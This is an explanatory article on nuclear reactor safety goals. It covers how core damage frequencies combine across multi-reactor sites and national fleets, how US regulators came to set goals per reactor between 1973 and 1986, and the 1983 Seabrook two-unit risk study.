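# Nuclear safety goals per reactor, and accident risk across sites and fleets

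## How accident frequencies add up across reactors, sites and fleets

A nuclear safety goal is a numerical target for how rarely a power reactor should have a serious accident, or for how little risk its accidents should add for people nearby. Regulators usually set the accident frequency targets per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. But most reactors share a site with other reactors, and more than four hundred operate worldwide. Even if every reactor meets its target, analysts still have to work out how often to expect an accident across a whole site or fleet. A fleet can mean all the reactors in a country, of one design, or in the world.

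On 17 January 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed 415 reactors in operation on its *In Operation & Suspended Operation* page, including 94 in the United States, 58 in China, 57 in France and 36 in Russia. It listed another 23 in suspended operation, 19 of them in Japan. A later IAEA publication gave 413 in operation at the end of 2025, according to *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026). The difference is too small to affect the arithmetic.

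The IAEA's methods report *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) states that 139 of the 191 nuclear power sites in the agency's database (73%) have more than one reactor. It adds that some sites listed separately could be treated as one in risk analysis. A few sites have seven or eight reactors, according to the IAEA's *A Bird's Eye View of Safety at Multi-Unit Nuclear Power Plants*. In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration's *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States* listed 54 plants: 19 with one reactor, 31 with two, three with three and one with four. So 75 of the 94 American reactors are at a plant with at least one other operating reactor.

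### Core damage, releases and the three levels of analysis

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and is seriously damaged, which engineers call core damage. The core damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year. A value of 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand, means that 10,000 reactors running for one year, or 1,000 running for ten, would have one core damage accident on average. It does not mean that a reactor will run safely for 10,000 years and then fail.

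Core damage does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant. Most power reactors sit inside a containment, a strong sealed structure meant to keep radioactive material in. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where much of one core melted in 1979, the containment held most of the radioactive material. Regulators therefore use a second measure, the large release frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that release a large amount of radioactive material into the surroundings. Some rules count only early releases, which happen before people nearby have had time to leave.

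Serious accidents are too rare for analysts to obtain such numbers by counting, so they calculate them using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), often called probabilistic safety assessment outside the United States. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to an American study of the Fukushima accident, defines risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. To answer them, analysts list accident sequences and estimate the frequency and consequences of each.

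Every sequence begins with an initiating event, a disturbance such as an earthquake or the loss of power from the grid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses grid power once in 50 years, that all its emergency diesel generators fail in one of every 1,000 such losses, and that the crew then fails to restore power in time in one of every ten cases. This sequence contributes 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ core damage accidents per reactor-year. The core damage frequency is the sum of the contributions from all sequences.

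Two generators that each fail once in a hundred attempts would both fail once in ten thousand if their failures were independent. But the same faulty part or maintenance mistake can disable both. Analysts call this a common-cause failure, and they have to model it separately because multiplying the two probabilities would make the pair look far more reliable than it is. The same problem arises at every larger scale.

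PRAs come in three levels. A Level 1 PRA estimates the core damage frequency. Level 2 follows the accident through the containment to estimate the size and timing of any release. Level 3 estimates the resulting injuries, deaths and economic losses outside the plant. The National Research Council explains that the result at any level is usually a frequency with a probability distribution, which shows how uncertain the analysts are about the true frequency.

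### Goals and requirements

The usual figures in the United States are 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a large release. They grew out of debates in the 1970s and 1980s. A reactor whose core damage frequency is exactly 10⁻⁴ meets the release figure only if no more than one in a hundred core damage accidents leads to a large release, so the two figures together also imply an expected level of containment performance.

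Two further goals, the quantitative health objectives, limit the risk to people living near a reactor. Reactor accidents should raise their risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1%, and their risk of death from cancer by no more than 0.1%. For instance, if 5 people in 10,000 die in other accidents each year, the first objective allows reactor accidents to add 5 deaths per 10 million people a year.

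All of these are aims, whereas a licensing requirement is a condition that an operator must meet to build or run a reactor, and that the regulator can enforce. In the United States, the binding requirements of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders, according to the NRC's history of the subject, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). The legal standard behind them is "adequate protection" of public health and safety, a phrase from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that Congress left for the regulator to interpret. A plant with a calculated core damage frequency somewhat above 10⁻⁴ has missed a goal, but it has not violated its licence for that reason alone.

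### Two reactors on one site

The IAEA observes that PRAs usually cover one reactor and assume that its neighbours are safe. To express accident frequency for a whole site, analysts need a second unit, the site-year, which is one site operating for one year. On a site with two reactors, one site-year contains two reactor-years.

Take two identical reactors, each with core damage frequency L. Some of the accidents that damage the first reactor also damage the second at about the same time. These are multi-unit accidents; call their frequency M. Adding L and L counts every one of them twice, once for each reactor, so M has to come off once:

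Site core damage frequency = 2L − M

The site core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per site-year that damage at least one core. M is the multi-unit core damage frequency, the expected number per site-year that damage two or more. The expected number of damaged cores behaves differently. Accidents confined to the first reactor occur with frequency L − M, and so do accidents confined to the second, while each accident in the overlap damages two cores:

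Expected damaged cores = (L − M) + (L − M) + 2M = 2L

The overlap cancels out. If L is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and M is 10⁻⁵, the site has 9 × 10⁻⁵ accidents and 10⁻⁴ damaged cores per site-year. The table shows this case between the two extremes, with frequencies given as accidents per 100,000 site-years so that they are whole numbers.

| Dependence between the two reactors | Accidents damaging one core | Accidents damaging both cores | All accidents | Damaged cores |
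|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap (M = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Some overlap (M = 10⁻⁵) | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Complete overlap (M = L = 5 × 10⁻⁵) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If each reactor's own frequency stays fixed, dependence makes accidents fewer but larger. A regulator who set a goal only for site core damage frequency would rank the bottom row as the safest site, although every accident there damages both cores. A regulator who counted only damaged cores would see no difference between the rows. Neither number is enough unless a two-core accident does exactly twice the harm of a one-core accident, and it may well do more, for example if one emergency crew has to handle both reactors.

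If the two reactors failed independently, the chance of both suffering core damage in the same year would be L × L, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 4,000 times smaller than the M in the example. A realistic overlap comes from shared causes, such as an earthquake or grid failure that strikes both units, a common-cause failure in equipment of the same make, or the failure of a system that both units use. Analysts often estimate the overlap by assigning coupling factors, which are assumed probabilities that a failure in one unit also occurs in the other.

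Shared systems can also lower L. Marina Röwekamp, who chaired a working group on risk assessment at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, said at the meeting the IAEA describes that these systems can be an advantage or a disadvantage in an accident. Suppose that a generator which either reactor can use cuts L from 5 to 4 per 100,000 reactor-years but doubles M from 1 to 2 per 100,000 site-years. Per 100,000 site-years, accidents that damage only one core fall from 8 to 4, and accidents that damage both rise from 1 to 2. The shared generator is then worth having unless one double accident is worse than four single ones. A core damage frequency for one reactor would not show the increase in double accidents.

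Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) summarise the NRC's study of an American site with two nearly identical reactors in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*. For the plant as it stood in 2012, they report a core damage frequency of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for a single reactor, slightly above the usual goal, and a multi-unit core damage frequency of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, both per year of operation at power. About a tenth of the accidents that damage one reactor therefore damage the other as well. Simple addition gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the site, only about 5% above the 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ that the formula gives. An analyst who simply adds the frequencies mainly loses the information that roughly one accident in eighteen at this site would involve both reactors.

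Studies use similar terms for different frequencies, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Cooper and Kuritzky use "single unit" core damage frequency for L, the whole frequency for one reactor, including accidents that damage both reactors. The IAEA uses nearly the same term for the frequency of accidents that damage exactly one reactor, added up over the site, which is 2(L − M) in the notation above. For the American site, the first definition gives 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ and the second gives 2.24 × 10⁻⁴. Both publications also treat reactor cores as only part of a site's risk, since spent fuel pools and casks hold radioactive material too.

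On a site with more than two reactors, an accident may damage one core, several or all of them, but the same method of counting applies. For n identical reactors, the expected number of damaged cores per site-year is always nL. The site core damage frequency lies between L, if every accident damages all the cores, and nL, if no accident damages more than one. An eight-reactor site on which each unit just meets the 10⁻⁴ goal could therefore average anywhere from one core damage accident in 10,000 years to one in 1,250 years.

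### From the site to the fleet

A fleet of N reactors running for T years accumulates NT reactor-years. If each reactor has a core damage frequency of L per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents is NLT. For example, 100 reactors running for 20 years accumulate 2,000 reactor-years, so at a frequency of 10⁻⁴ the expected number of accidents is 0.2.

An expected number is not a probability, as becomes obvious once it passes 1. To find the chance of at least one accident, start from the chance of none. Each reactor gets through a given year without core damage with probability very close to 1 − L. If the reactors are independent, the chance that all of them do so in every year is (1 − L) multiplied by itself NT times, which for small L is almost exactly exp(−NLT). Hence:

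Chance of at least one accident = 1 − exp(−NLT)

In the example, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%, and the chance of two or more is just under 2%. For large releases at the 10⁻⁶ figure, the expected number of accidents in the same fleet over the same 20 years is 0.002, and the chance of at least one is 0.2%.

When NLT is small, the expected number of accidents and the chance of at least one are nearly equal, and people often treat them as interchangeable. The difference grows with the size of the fleet. If all 415 operating reactors had a core damage frequency of exactly 10⁻⁴ per year, the world would average one core damage accident about every 24 years. Over 20 years, the expected number would be 0.83 and the chance of at least one would be 56%. These figures assume that every reactor just meets the American goal. The real frequency could be higher or lower.

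The chance of at least one accident depends on whether the reactors' accidents are independent, but the expected number of damaged cores does not. If the 100 reactors are on 50 two-reactor sites, and a fifth of each reactor's accidents also damage its neighbour, as in the site example, each site has an expected 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per year. Over 20 years, the expected number of damaged cores across the fleet is still 0.2, but the expected number of accidents falls from 0.2 to 0.18, and the chance of at least one falls from 18% to about 16%.

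Even reactors hundreds of kilometres apart can depend on one another, because a mistake in L can affect them all. Suppose the 100 reactors share a design, and analysts think its true core damage frequency is equally likely to be 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The average is still 10⁻⁴, and the expected number of accidents over 20 years is still 0.2. The chance of at least one accident falls slightly, to 17%, but the chance of two or more rises from 1.8% to 2.6%, because a design that is worse than analysts believed is worse at every reactor.

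The fleet may also become much larger. Hunt reports IAEA projections in which small modular reactors, defined by the agency as units of up to 300 megawatts, could provide 120 gigawatts by 2060 in the low case and 284 gigawatts in the high case. The low case would take 400 units averaging 300 megawatts, or 480 averaging 250. The high case would take 946 or 1,136. A thousand additional reactors that each just met the 10⁻⁴ goal would add one expected core damage accident every ten years, although a small core contains less radioactive material than a large one. If today's 415 reactors also stayed in service, every reactor, old and new, would need a core damage frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to keep the world's total at the level expected from 415 reactors that each just met the goal.

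## 1973 to 1986: why the goals were set per reactor

To set several of the first safety goals, American regulators and industry groups decided how often they would tolerate a serious accident anywhere in the country, then divided that frequency by the number of reactors they assumed the country would eventually run. This gave them a limit for each reactor. By 1986 only these limits remained, without the national totals used to calculate them.

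### Numbers worked back from a national programme

In the 1950s and 1960s, regulators had no method for calculating how often a reactor would have an accident. They required each plant to cope with a few hypothetical accidents, about which they made pessimistic assumptions. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging reactors by both the frequency and the consequences of their accidents, measuring the consequences by the amount of radioactive iodine released.

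A figure for American reactors followed in 1973. The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, were studying cases in which a fairly common disturbance ought to make a reactor shut down automatically but the shutdown system fails. According to the NRC, they suggested that serious accidents should occur less than once per million reactor-years. By a serious accident they meant one that exposed people to more than the doses in the siting regulations, 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is an older unit of radiation dose.)

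Ernst (1978), in *Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses*, explained where the million came from. Malcolm Ernst was an assistant director at the NRC, and ATWS, short for "anticipated transient without scram", is the engineers' name for the shutdown failures above. The staff had wanted no more than one serious accident in 1,000 years, and had assumed that 1,000 reactors would eventually operate:

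(1 accident ÷ 1,000 years) ÷ 1,000 reactors = 10⁻⁶ accidents per reactor-year

They then allotted a tenth of this, 10⁻⁷, to shutdown failures. Ernst noted that the objective was an average over all the country's reactors. The NRC's guidance on explosions and other hazards near a plant instead set a limit for each plant, without reference to any overall objective.

Ernst was writing five years after the event, and the staff may have had 10⁻⁶ in mind before they did the division. The Atomic Energy Commission had polled experts in the 1950s and put the probability of a catastrophic accident in the range of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. But the assumption of 1,000 reactors was certainly in use at the time. The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, was the first to calculate accident risk for American plants in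 detail, and the NRC's summary of it has a section on the chance of a meltdown in 2000 if 1,000 reactors were operating. At the study's core melt frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, that chance would be about 5%.

By 1978 the staff thought that the country might have closer to 500 reactors by 2000. If they had kept the aim of one accident in 1,000 years, the limit for each reactor would have been 2 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per year, and the tenth of that allotted to shutdown failures would have risen from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Instead they proposed 10⁻⁶ for shutdown failures alone, which was a tenfold increase. The smaller fleet accounts for only a factor of two. The Reactor Safety Study had found that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, and the staff now started from a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for all accidents that exceed the siting doses, which accounts for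 the other factor of five. Across 500 reactors, that frequency means one such accident every 200 years.

The staff had started from the national total in 1973, but in 1978 they used it to check a figure they had reached by another route. Ernst reported that under very pessimistic assumptions 500 reactors would pose slightly less risk than aircraft crashes pose to people on the ground, and that a realistic estimate would probably be much lower.

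Industry proposals also began from the national programme. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across the expected population of reactors. It therefore proposed a limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for serious core damage. If "several decades" means 30 to 70 years, this limit implies a population of roughly 140 to 330 reactors. Besides preventing radiation deaths, the forum wanted to spare people near plants the stress of an accident and to limit the economic risk.

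Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell of General Atomic, a reactor developer, based their boundary of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year on the projected lifetime of the whole American programme. An event at least that frequent had an even or better chance of happening during that lifetime, and they wanted designers to prevent it from injuring the public. They also wanted some protection against rarer events, down to 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, at which an event had a 90% chance of never happening. Events below 10⁻⁶ were 99% certain never to happen.

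These percentages imply that they had in mind a programme of some 7,000 to 10,000 reactor-years, or 175 to 250 reactors running for 40 years each. The chance that an event of frequency f never happens in R reactor-years is exp(−fR). Setting this to 50% for f = 10⁻⁴ gives R of about 6,900, 90% for 10⁻⁵ gives about 10,500, and 99% for 10⁻⁶ gives about 10,000.

| Proposal | Limit per reactor-year | National aim | Programme behind the limit |
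|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission staff, 1973 | 10⁻⁶ for doses above the siting limits | One accident in 1,000 years | 1,000 reactors |
| Atomic Industrial Forum, 1981 | 10⁻⁴ for serious core damage | One accident in several decades | About 140 to 330 reactors |
| General Atomic, 1981 | 10⁻⁴ for events that must not injure the public | Cover events with an even chance or more of ever happening | About 7,000 to 10,000 reactor-years |

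The United States had only about 100 reactors by the mid-1980s. With a fleet of that size, the 1973 method would have allowed each reactor 10⁻⁵ accidents per year, ten times the figure that the staff chose. The forum's limit would give one serious accident per century, a lower rate than the forum had sought. Because fewer reactors were built than expected, these limits protected the country more than intended. A larger fleet than expected would have made them less protective, and the limits included nothing that would have revealed the problem.

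### A limit per unit of electricity

In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts that advises the NRC, proposed 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year as an interim limit, but for a worse accident than the staff had in mind, one comparable to the crash of a mid-sized airliner. In October 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, the committee sent the NRC a full set of trial goals, which it published as *An Approach to Quantitative Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-0739).

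The committee set a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for large-scale fuel melting. It chose this figure because it doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that a reactor was much safer, given earthquakes, sabotage and other causes of multiple failures. For the same reason, it also set a limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release. People therefore arrived at 10⁻⁴ in at least two ways, one based on a tolerable national total and the other, the committee's, on what analysts could hope to demonstrate. This may be why the figure lasted after the projections had failed.

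The committee set limits on deaths across society per 10¹⁰ kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 80% of the time takes about 17 months to generate. An NRC (1980) letter to Commissioner Victor Gilinsky cites an estimate of 10 to 200 deaths from generating that much electricity with coal. The committee set its upper limit for delayed cancer deaths from nuclear accidents at 10, the bottom of that range, and its goal at fewer than two. For early deaths, it made both figures five times stricter, with an upper limit of 2 and a goal of 0.4.

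These limits were looser than the industry's. At two deaths per 10¹⁰ kilowatt-hours, the same reactor would be allowed to cause an average of 1.4 delayed cancer deaths a year. The Atomic Industrial Forum proposed a limit of 0.1 deaths a year for the same capacity. For 100 such reactors, the two limits would allow 140 and 10 deaths a year, respectively.

A limit per kilowatt-hour does not depend on how engineers divide output among reactors or sites. Two 500-megawatt reactors together get the same allowance as one 1,000-megawatt reactor, whereas a limit per reactor would give them twice as much. The national total still grows with the industry, but only in proportion to the electricity people receive.

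The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using what it called a risk aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If this works as an exponent, as such coefficients usually do, an accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000, and doubling the number of deaths makes an accident count 2.3 times as much. Simultaneous releases from two reactors would then count for more than two separate releases of the same size, a difference that could not be captured by any of the limits on accident frequency.

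### From risk per site to risk per plant

In February 1982 the Commission, the appointed members who head the NRC, published draft goals. Its guideline for core melts was already set per reactor, at normally less than one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. But the two health guidelines, the forerunners of the quantitative health objectives, covered the risk to people near "a nuclear power plant site", so all the reactors on a site had to share each 0.1% allowance.

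Some commenters on the draft objected that this would impose tighter requirements on plants at multi-unit sites. In effect, each reactor at a two-reactor site would have had half the risk allowance of a reactor on its own, and each reactor at a four-reactor site a quarter. The Commission agreed, and in 1983 it changed the guidelines from risk per site to risk per plant, where a plant meant one reactor. The NRC's *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk* quotes the Commission's explanation that it "decided not to impose a regulatory bias against multiunit sites".

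After the change, two reactors could together add 0.2% to a neighbour's risk, and four could add 0.4%. In the earlier example of accidental deaths, the allowance rises from 5 a year per 10 million people for one reactor to 20 for four. These risks are still small, and the Commission later wrote that an addition above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. But it had justified the 0.1% limit by saying that people near a plant should have no special concern about living there, and those people live near all the reactors on the site.

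If accidents at two reactors never coincide, analysts can find the risk to people living nearby by adding the risks calculated for each reactor. If accidents can happen at the same time, adding may give the wrong total, because radiation kills quickly only above a certain dose. Two releases that would each leave a person below that dose could together be fatal, but an analyst who studied each reactor alone would count no early deaths.

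In 1985 the advisory committee pointed out that the cancer objective was really a goal for individuals, because it did not depend on how many people an accident would affect. If 2 people in 1,000 die of cancer each year, the objective allows reactor accidents to add 2 deaths a year per million people. That is an average of 0.02 deaths a year for a plant with 10,000 people living in the area and 2 for a plant with a million, yet both plants meet the objective equally well. The Commission kept a broader goal, stated in words, that the risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity, but that goal included no limit on total deaths.

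A cost-benefit test would have counted the total dose avoided, but the Commission narrowed its use too. The 1982 draft valued a reduction of one man-rem at $1,000. One man-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, so a million people who each receive a thousandth of a rem receive 1,000 man-rem in total. Under the test, an improvement that protected more people, or made two reactors safer at once, would have justified more spending, even where the plant already met the health guidelines. In 1983 the Commission told staff to use the test mainly where a plant missed a goal, and in 1986 it left the test out of the policy statement.

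### Rules for reactors that share a site

The regulations did address accidents at neighbouring reactors. General Design Criterion 5 allows reactors to share equipment that is important to safety only if sharing will not significantly impair the equipment's safety functions. If one reactor has an accident, operators must still be able to shut down and cool the others in an orderly way.

A siting rule, 10 CFR 100.11(b), covered the size of the exclusion area immediately around a plant, the size of the low population zone beyond it, and the distance to the nearest population centre. The operator could work these out for each reactor separately if an accident in one would not start an accident in another. If the reactors were so interconnected that an accident in one could affect the safety of another, the operator had to assume that all of them released radioactive material at the same time.

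The siting rule therefore assumed that accidents at two reactors would either never coincide or always coincide, without estimating how often they would. Its only test was whether an accident at one reactor could spread to the other. Two reactors that shared no equipment and had no effect on each other would count as independent, although one earthquake could damage both. Some neighbouring reactors that belong to separate plants also face essentially the same external hazards. The NRC's examples are Hope Creek, which is next to the two Salem reactors, and FitzPatrick, which is next to the two at Nine Mile Point.

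After Three Mile Island, the NRC's action plan of May 1980 included new rules, in two phases, on accidents that damage the core. For the second phase, the staff identified a need to consider how an accident at one reactor would affect another on the same site. In March 1983 the Commission told the staff to drop the subject because it believed that work on severe accidents at multi-unit sites had "minimal value for improved safety". When the NRC later issued its final policy statement on severe accidents, it withdrew its 1980 notice of possible rules on them.

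The Commission dropped the study of multi-unit accidents in the same month that it issued the revised goals. Either decision might have been reasonable if the other had gone differently. Operators would have had to estimate the overlap to show that they met goals for the whole site. The NRC could also have learned from a continued study whether goals for single reactors missed much of the risk. The NRC acknowledges that it instead had no regulatory reason to estimate the total risk of a site. One exception was the operator of Seabrook in New Hampshire, which commissioned a study of two reactors together.

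### The 45% estimate

In 1985 the NRC told Congress it estimated a 45% chance of a core melt within 20 years at one of the country's roughly 100 reactors. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Complacency on Nuclear Safety* repeated the figure in May 1986, soon after the Chernobyl accident, and attributed it to safety analyses of several American plants.

To find the average core melt frequency behind it, start from the chance that no core melts, which is 55%. Over 100 × 20 = 2,000 reactor-years:

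exp(−2,000 × L) = 0.55

L = −ln(0.55) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

This rate is three times the 10⁻⁴ in the Commission's 1983 objective. It corresponds to an expected 0.6 core melts in 20 years, or about one every 33 years. The chance of at least one melt in those 20 years is 45%, compared with 18% in the earlier example of 100 reactors at exactly 10⁻⁴, and the chance of two or more is 12%.

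The 45% figure alarmed people, whereas 3 × 10⁻⁴ probably would not have, although both describe the same fleet. A letter of 21 August 1985 asked the chairman to explain the probabilities, and the NRC pointed out in reply that even a single short-term death was less likely than a core melt. This was fair, since most melts need not kill anyone quickly, but it did not change the probability of a melt.

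When a correspondent proposed in May 1990 to publish a figure for the next decade, the NRC urged "considerable caution" about averages from the 1985 estimates. The caution was justified because analysts had studied only some of the plants, and the result is sensitive to the average they extend to the rest. If the true average were three times as high, the chance over 20 years would rise from 45% to 83%, and if it were a third as high, the chance would fall to 18%.

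An average can also hide a few high-risk plants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 reactors have a core melt frequency of 10⁻⁴ and the other ten have 2.1 × 10⁻³. The average is 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the chance of a melt in 20 years is again 45%, but the ten weak reactors account for 70% of the expected melts. Improving only those ten to 10⁻⁴ would cut the national chance to 18%. So the estimate was alarming enough to justify a closer look at individual plants, but it could not be used to tell which ones needed work. The article in the Los Angeles Times called for a re-examination of all 100, with rapid improvement at the weak performers.

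The article also criticized the Commission for rejecting changes that would have halved the risk of a severe accident at Indian Point, a two-reactor site with more people living nearby than any other in the country. If those reactors had average risk, the changes would have reduced the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country only from 45% to 44.7%. The case for the changes depended on the number of people nearby, which neither a count of accidents nor a percentage limit on individual risk takes into account.

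### National goals in 1986

The Commission issued its final policy statement in August 1986. It adopted the two health objectives per plant and applied the cancer objective to people within 10 miles of the plant, rather than the 50 miles used in earlier versions. It left out the numerical objective for core melts and instead promised a regulatory programme aimed at "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would occur at an American plant. It also proposed, for further study by the staff, that a large release should occur less than once per million years of reactor operation, a figure the advisory committee had recommended in April.

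Commissioner Frederick Bernthal supported the statement but added his own views, in which he set out goals for the whole country. Severe core damage should happen no more than once in 100 years, and an accident with substantial damage offsite no more than once in 1,000. With about 100 reactors, these become:

(1 ÷ 100 years) ÷ 100 reactors = 10⁻⁴ severe core damage accidents per reactor-year

(1 ÷ 1,000 years) ÷ 100 reactors = 10⁻⁵ accidents with substantial offsite damage per reactor-year

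Bernthal granted that the criteria the Commission adopted could be read as stricter than his. For releases, they were stricter if "large release" and "substantial offsite damage" mean about the same thing. At 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, 100 reactors would have a large release once in 10,000 years, a tenth as often as he would have allowed. For core damage, the Commission's aim of no accident at all was also stricter, at least on paper, than his limit of one per century.

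That aim is hard to use without a number. Suppose "reasonable assurance" means a 95% chance that 100 reactors run for 40 years without severe core damage. Each reactor would then need a core damage frequency of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. At 10⁻⁴ per year, the chance is only 67%. The Commission did not specify a probability, so nobody could tell from the statement whether the existing fleet complied. Bernthal's version could be checked, because it set a numerical limit. By the NRC's 1985 estimate, the country could expect three core melts per century, three times that limit.

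His goals also have gaps. Like a goal for site core damage frequency, they count damage to two cores as one accident, and they do not specify who has to improve when the country exceeds the limit.

### Whether the per-reactor basis was justified

A limit per reactor has advantages as a rule for operators. Each reactor has its own licence, and its owner can change the equipment and the crew's training but can't control how many reactors other companies build. If the NRC had limited the whole country to an average of one severe accident per century, each of 100 reactors could have had an accident frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year. With 200 reactors, the NRC would have had to either lower the limit to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year for all of them, which would have meant expensive changes to existing plants, or hold new reactors to a much stricter limit than existing ones. If the existing reactors had already used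 the full allowance, there would have been none left for new ones.

Forecasts of the fleet's size were also too inaccurate to base a rule on. The expected fleet fell from 1,000 reactors to 500, and the actual fleet was about 100. Under the 1973 method, the limit for each reactor would have risen from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and then to 10⁻⁵ within the working life of one plant. A reactor's design should not have to change because a distant one was cancelled.

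These reasons apply only weakly to a site. The NRC usually knows how many reactors a site has or will have, one company often runs them all, and the same people live near them. The Commission rejected limits per site for a different reason, fairness between sites. Suppose that two reactors each add 0.08% to the risk of people nearby. On one site they would exceed a site limit of 0.1%, but on separate sites both would meet it. If the two areas are equally populated, using two sites exposes twice as many people and leaves the expected number of deaths the same, so a company might well have questioned how the extra site benefited the public.

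The public benefits because no one person bears both risks. The 1982 version was more consistent, since the Commission had expressed its health limits as risks to individuals, and its first qualitative goal is that individuals should bear no significant additional risk. In the United States, though, the difference was never very large. Few sites have more than two or three reactors, and a factor of two or three is small compared with the uncertainty in most risk assessments. The more serious drawback of setting the goals per reactor was that operators had no reason to investigate how often their reactors would fail together.

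Another defence of a limit that lets total risk grow with the fleet is that 200 reactors produce about twice as much electricity as 100 of the same size. If the alternative is coal, the reactors may prevent more deaths than they cause. This is a good argument for the advisory committee's limit per kilowatt-hour, but a weaker one for a limit per reactor, because ten 100-megawatt reactors would have ten times the combined allowance for core damage accidents of one 1,000-megawatt reactor while producing the same amount of power.

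Some of the harm from an accident also falls on the rest of the industry. The Commission warned in 1986 that severe core damage could erode public confidence in nuclear power and make the industry's future less predictable, apart from any effect on health. Chauncey Starr of the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute had argued in 1981 that a company's financial interest in protecting its plant could be a stricter constraint than public concern about health. That may be true of the company's own losses, but the owners of other reactors share this wider harm, and their chance of suffering it depends on the number of reactors in the country as well as the safety of each.

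The NRC intended the goals as a test of the fleet's regulations, not of each reactor individually. In May 1987 its advisory committee recommended using them to judge whether the regulations were adequate, with risk studies of particular plants serving as a sample. The committee again proposed an average core melt frequency below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for "all but a few existing plants", and the Commission supported its approach that November. However, the committee's numerical criteria still included no limit on the number of accidents across the fleet.

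## 1983 to 2005: the first two-unit study and the dispute over modular reactors

The owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire published their study in 1983, when they still planned to run two reactors there. They later cancelled the second. More than 20 years afterwards, designers were proposing plants made up of many small reactors, and members of the NRC's advisory committee disagreed about whether such a plant should meet the same core damage goal as one large reactor. In *On The Issue of Integrated Risk*, the risk analyst Karl Fleming used the Seabrook results to criticize both sides.

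### The Seabrook results

The study was a Level 3 PRA of accidents that begin at full power, including those started by fires, floods and earthquakes. The analysts finished a PRA of the first reactor, then used it to build a simpler model of both reactors. To do this, they sorted the initiating events into three groups. Some, such as an earthquake, loss of grid power or a truck crash in the switchyard, would always affect both reactors. Others, such as loss of the service water that cools safety equipment, would affect both only under certain conditions. The rest, including pipe breaks and fires inside the plant, would affect one reactor at a time.

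| Seabrook, 1983 | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Core damage frequency of one reactor | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |
| Accidents damaging exactly one core | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ per site-year |
| Accidents damaging both cores | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per site-year |
| Site core damage frequency | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ per site-year |

The figures fit the formula for two identical reactors, since 2 × 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ minus 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. About 14% of the accidents that would damage a given reactor would also damage the other. If the two failed independently, the multi-unit core damage frequency would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per site-year, some 600 times lower. Fleming calls the result surprising because the reactors shared so little. Each had its own emergency diesel generators and service water pumps, and the reactors were about 500 feet apart. They mainly shared the grid connection and the cooling water intake tunnels.

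Earthquakes contributed 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ to the frequency of accidents that damaged both cores, or about 86% of the total. Loss of grid power contributed 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, flooding from outside 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and trucks hitting the transmission lines 10⁻⁷. Loss of grid power was the largest contributor to core damage at a single reactor, but it mattered less for the pair, partly because the analysts modelled it differently from earthquakes.

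After a loss of grid power, each reactor relied on two diesel generators. The analysts found eight past common-cause failures of generators that could have happened at Seabrook. They judged that seven would have disabled the two generators at one reactor, and that one would have disabled all four. They could therefore model a failure at one reactor separately from a failure at both. They had no such method for earthquakes, so they in effect used a coupling factor of 1, assuming that if shaking broke a component, it broke every similar component at both reactors.

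Fleming acknowledges that nobody knows how much this assumption exaggerated the seismic figure. If only half of those earthquakes had really damaged both cores, the multi-unit core damage frequency would have been about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, or 8% of the frequency for one reactor. If none had, it would have been 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 2%, which is still about 85 times the figure for independent reactors. The study is good evidence that multi-unit accidents are much more frequent than simple multiplication suggests, but weak evidence for the 14% figure.

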